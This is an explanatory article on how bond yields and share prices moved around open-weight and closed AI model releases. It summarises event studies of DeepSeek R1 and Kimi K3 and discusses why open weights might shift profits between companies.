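Long-term US bond yields have tended to rise around open releases and fall around closed ones, though the rise is less certain than the fall. Share prices show no common pattern. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its value. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors had the largest losses. US companies that were likely to use generative AI seem to have gained a little from R1. It is hard to say how much of this comes from open weights, because each release also brought news about a model's ability and price.

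### How an event study works

An event study compares an asset's price just before and just after some news. For shares, researchers usually subtract the return they would have expected without the news. In the simplest version, the abnormal return of share i on day t is

ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (aᵢ + bᵢRₘₜ),

where Rᵢₜ is the share's return, Rₘₜ is the market's return, and aᵢ and bᵢ describe how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose a share usually moves twice as much as the market, so b is 2 and a is zero. If the market falls 1.5% and the share falls 10%, the abnormal return is −7%. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over the days around the event.

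Measuring the market's reaction to a release works best when the news arrives at a known moment and nothing else happens at the same time. AI releases often meet neither condition. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that the evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its launch. A study that starts on the release day misses any reaction to earlier leaks, but one that starts weeks before captures more unrelated news. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration.

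Averaging over many releases reduces the effect of unrelated news, which should raise prices around some releases and lower them around others. But with a few dozen releases, much of that effect can remain in the average.

### Bond yields around 47 releases

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid. Yields rise when bond prices fall. Economists measure changes in yields in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point, so a yield that goes from 4.0% to 4.1% has risen by 10 basis points. An increase of that size would take about 2% off the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years.

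Government bond yields can respond to news about AI because they depend on what people expect from the whole economy. If people think AI will make them much richer, or that it may kill them, they have less reason to save now, and borrowers have to offer higher rates. News of faster AI progress should therefore raise long-term yields.

Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. In their original sample of 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024, long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points, according to MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates up to December 2025, all for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell again, mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13.

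The flagship models of those four companies are closed, so Björkegren collected 23 open and 24 closed releases from November 2022 to August 2025. From 15 business days before a release to 15 days after, long-term yields rose about 10 basis points for the median open release and fell about 10 for the median closed one. Across all releases, the net effect was roughly zero.

These medians ignore the overlap between releases. Each window covers 31 business days, so the 47 windows add up to 1,457 days, about twice the number of trading days in the whole period. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 on 7 August, which makes 6 August both the day after an open release and the day before a closed one. Björkegren's main estimates come from a regression that splits each day's change in yield among the releases near it:

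Δyₜ = μ + Σαₛ + Σβₛ + εₜ.

Here μ is the ordinary daily change, αₛ is the effect on a day s days from an open release, and βₛ is the corresponding effect for a closed release. The sums include every release within 15 business days. The total effect for each kind of release is the sum of its 31 daily effects. The method assumes that the effects of nearby releases add together.

The table shows the totals 15 business days after a release, in basis points. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a change at least this large if releases had no effect.

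| Bond | Open releases | Closed releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-year government | −4.5 (0.50) | −9.8 (0.07) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| 10-year government | +12.8 (0.07) | −19.5 (under 0.01) | 32.3 (under 0.01) |
| 30-year government | +12.8 (0.06) | −17.6 (0.01) | 30.4 (under 0.01) |
| 30-year government, inflation-protected | +6.8 (0.17) | −9.6 (0.05) | 16.4 (0.02) |
| Corporate, over 15 years | +16.2 (0.04) | −14.6 (0.06) | 30.8 (0.01) |

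### Which estimates are weakest?

The difference between open and closed releases is the most reliable result. Björkegren drew two random groups from the pooled release dates 5,000 times, and the real gap was unusually large compared with the gaps between those groups. It also remained when Björkegren used windows of 5 or 30 days on each side of a release, or adjusted for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. No single release accounted for the gap, but leaving out some pairs of releases made it statistically insignificant.

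The evidence for a rise around open releases is weaker. For government bonds, the p-values are just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and even these are probably too low, because Björkegren found that 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time. When the sample includes only releases from 2023 and 2024, the rise can't be distinguished from zero. The median rise of 10 basis points is also mostly within the range that randomly chosen dates would produce.

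The estimates for shares are weaker still. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia, Microsoft and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. With the 2025 releases included, the difference for the S&P 500 index of large American companies shrinks to about zero. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the releases they studied.

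The timing is another reason for caution. By the day before a closed release, 30-year yields had already fallen by 12.2 of the eventual 17.6 basis points. Leaks could explain this, but so could other news that happened to come first.

The effects also look too large when added together. At 17.6 basis points each, 24 closed releases would have lowered the 30-year yield by 4.2 percentage points relative to its trend, which is about the average long-term yield in 2023 and 2024. The 23 open releases would have added back 2.9 points. AI may have moved bond yields, but these estimates probably also include the effect of something else.

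Andrews and Farboodi added to their analysis 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open. Yields still fell around releases that brought forecasts forward, but the result was less statistically significant. This could be because open releases raised yields, as Björkegren found, or because they had no effect.

### Why might bond investors care about openness?

In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption or think an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, has become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30. They find the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives.

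One explanation is that faster growth from AI would improve government finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) cites official estimates that if US productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade, tax revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would do the reverse, so good news about AI could make US government debt safer and lower its yield. The price of insurance against a US government default should then have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in it. The explanation also doesn't fit open models well, since the government would collect taxes on growth from free models too.

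Another explanation is that open and closed releases distribute wealth differently. If a closed release mainly benefits wealthy shareholders, who save much of what they gain, the extra savings push yields down. An open release may spread the gains more widely. Björkegren suggests that it could also lead many more companies to borrow to invest in AI, which would push yields up. This would explain why yields fall after closed releases and rise after open ones, but Björkegren doesn't test whether companies borrow more after open releases.

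Investors might also have been reacting to other traits common among open models. Open models are usually further from the frontier, and many are Chinese. Björkegren divided the releases by ability, distance from the frontier and change in Metaculus forecasts, and divided the open ones by whether a Chinese company had made them. None of these divisions explained the movements as consistently as openness did, but each group had so few releases that the tests could easily have missed a real difference. Open and closed releases may also have happened to coincide with different economic news.

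### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Examining two releases can show which companies investors expected to win or lose. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy compares R1 with Kimi K3.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Closing prices compared | 24 and 27 January | 15 and 17 July |
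| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No share price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No share price | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but the largest losses were in different places. Taboga attributes this to what each release suggested about costs. DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million input tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. DeepSeek said the computing used to train R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. If developers could build and run models this cheaply, they might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

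Moonshot made no comparable claim about Kimi K3. It charged $3 per million input tokens, more than twice the price of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The release showed that one more company could build a model near the frontier. This was bad for Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and for MiniMax, which also sold open models and had few other businesses.

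Taboga warns that these returns don't measure the effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies, and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have made the losses larger or smaller, so the figures aren't even an upper limit on the effect of a release. Taboga also doesn't subtract each share's normal expected return, as a formal event study would.

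Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had publicly traded shares in January 2025, so nobody can know whether R1 would have hurt them as much as Kimi K3 did. The contrast between Nvidia's two losses is better evidence that investors interpreted the releases differently.

### Do open weights destroy profits or move them?

Taboga argues that open weights move profits from one part of the AI industry to another. Customers usually buy a model as part of a service that also includes software that works with the model, access to current information, computers to run the model and a contract. Publishing the weights gives away only the model, so companies that sell little else may lose profits, while those that control the other parts can keep charging for them.

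Some of the July returns fit this argument. Alibaba and Tencent lost only 0.7% and 1.3%, and Xiaomi gained 3.9%, although all three develop their own models. They also have other large businesses, such as cloud computing, social media and phones. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Companies with spare chips could earn money from that demand once they had the weights.

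Alphabet fits this pattern less well. Its shares fell 6.5%, more than Nvidia's, even though it has its own chips, cloud business and search engine. Taboga points out that the fall was still far smaller than Zhipu's. Other news might explain Alphabet's fall, but it might also explain some of the returns that do fit the pattern.

Later events suggest that investors were too pessimistic about Nvidia in January 2025. Its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Cheaper models may have encouraged people to use AI so much more that developers needed more chips, but demand might have grown as much without R1.

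### Who gained from DeepSeek's release?

If releasing a model's weights shifts profits between companies, some should gain. *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (Zhao, 2026) examines whether companies that use AI do. When DeepSeek released R1, US firms with high exposure to generative AI earned an abnormal return 1.2 percentage points higher than other firms.

In a 2025 draft of the study, Zhao counted a firm as highly exposed if it had mentioned generative AI at least once in its earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. Of 3,474 firms, 733 met this test. The sample left out companies that develop the models or make computer hardware. Zhao measured abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January 2025 and adjusted them for industry, size, profitability and several other differences between firms.

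The gain was larger for small and young firms, which may have found closed models too expensive. It was also larger for firms in competitive industries, firms that spend heavily on research, and business and personal services, all of which may worry more about sending confidential data to OpenAI. The second pattern is more informative about openness, because a cheap closed model could also have reduced costs but would still have required firms to send their data to someone else.

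Zhao checked in two ways whether the gain was a coincidence. Firms that had talked about tariffs in their earnings calls showed no similar gain, and AI-exposed firms had not done better in the days before the release. The AI-exposed firms kept doing better for about a month afterwards, so the gain wasn't just a burst of enthusiasm.

The main weakness is that the data for all 3,474 firms come from the same week. If investors sold chip companies and bought software companies for reasons other than the release, hundreds of AI-exposed firms would have risen together. Zhao's statistical tests don't fully allow for this and probably make the result look more certain than it is. Comparing the same two groups in hundreds of other weeks would show how often a gap of 1.2 points appears by chance.

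Zhao also estimates that the exposed firms gained $200.4 billion in total, by multiplying their average gain of 1.2% by their combined value of about $16.7 trillion. This is probably too high, because the average counts every firm equally, while large firms make up most of the combined value and gained less.

In the same period, model developers and hardware makers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Both results support Taboga's idea that profits moved, but R1 was both cheap and open, and neither study can separate the effect of its low cost from the effect of its open weights.

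### What do published weights tell investors?

Investors can't work out a closed developer's costs from its price, because a low price could mean that the model is efficient or that the developer is selling at a loss to attract customers. Once the weights are released, anyone can run the model on known hardware, measure how many answers it produces in an hour and work out the cost of each. Zhao cites estimates that the chips needed to run a compressed version of R1 cost between $100,000 and $120,000. Competing hosts also have to charge enough to cover their costs, so their prices give investors a rough idea of what the model costs to run.

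Published weights matter less for testing a model's ability, because outsiders can also test a closed model through its API, although the developer may change the model between tests. Artificial Analysis ran the same tests on Kimi K3 and its closed competitors. The full set cost $2,437 to run on Kimi K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost on GPT-5.6 Sol. The saving was smaller than the 40% to 50% suggested by the price per token, because Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model.

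Outsiders also can't confirm from the weights what a developer spent on training. They can estimate the computing used in the final training run, but the weights don't show how many failed experiments came before it. DeepSeek's figure excluded such experiments, and later analyses questioned its claims about costs. According to market commentary that Taboga cites, these claims were partly why investors sold chip shares.

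DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January, but Nvidia's shares didn't fall sharply until 27 January, after outsiders had analysed the model. The delay seems to fit the idea that investors learned from the weights, since some of those analyses may have depended on running the model.

Publicity explains the delay at least as well. DeepSeek had published its training cost in late December, a month before share prices fell. Its app became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States on 26 January, the day before the fall, and American searches for the company peaked on 28 January. The app ran on DeepSeek's own servers, so it could have become just as popular if the weights had stayed private.

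Kimi K3 is a harder case for this idea. Share prices reacted almost immediately, when Moonshot had scheduled the weights for release but not yet released them. Investors could use the API, read the first test results and expect the weights to follow, but they couldn't yet have learned anything from the weights. They had also seen what happened after R1, which may be why they reacted so much faster this time.
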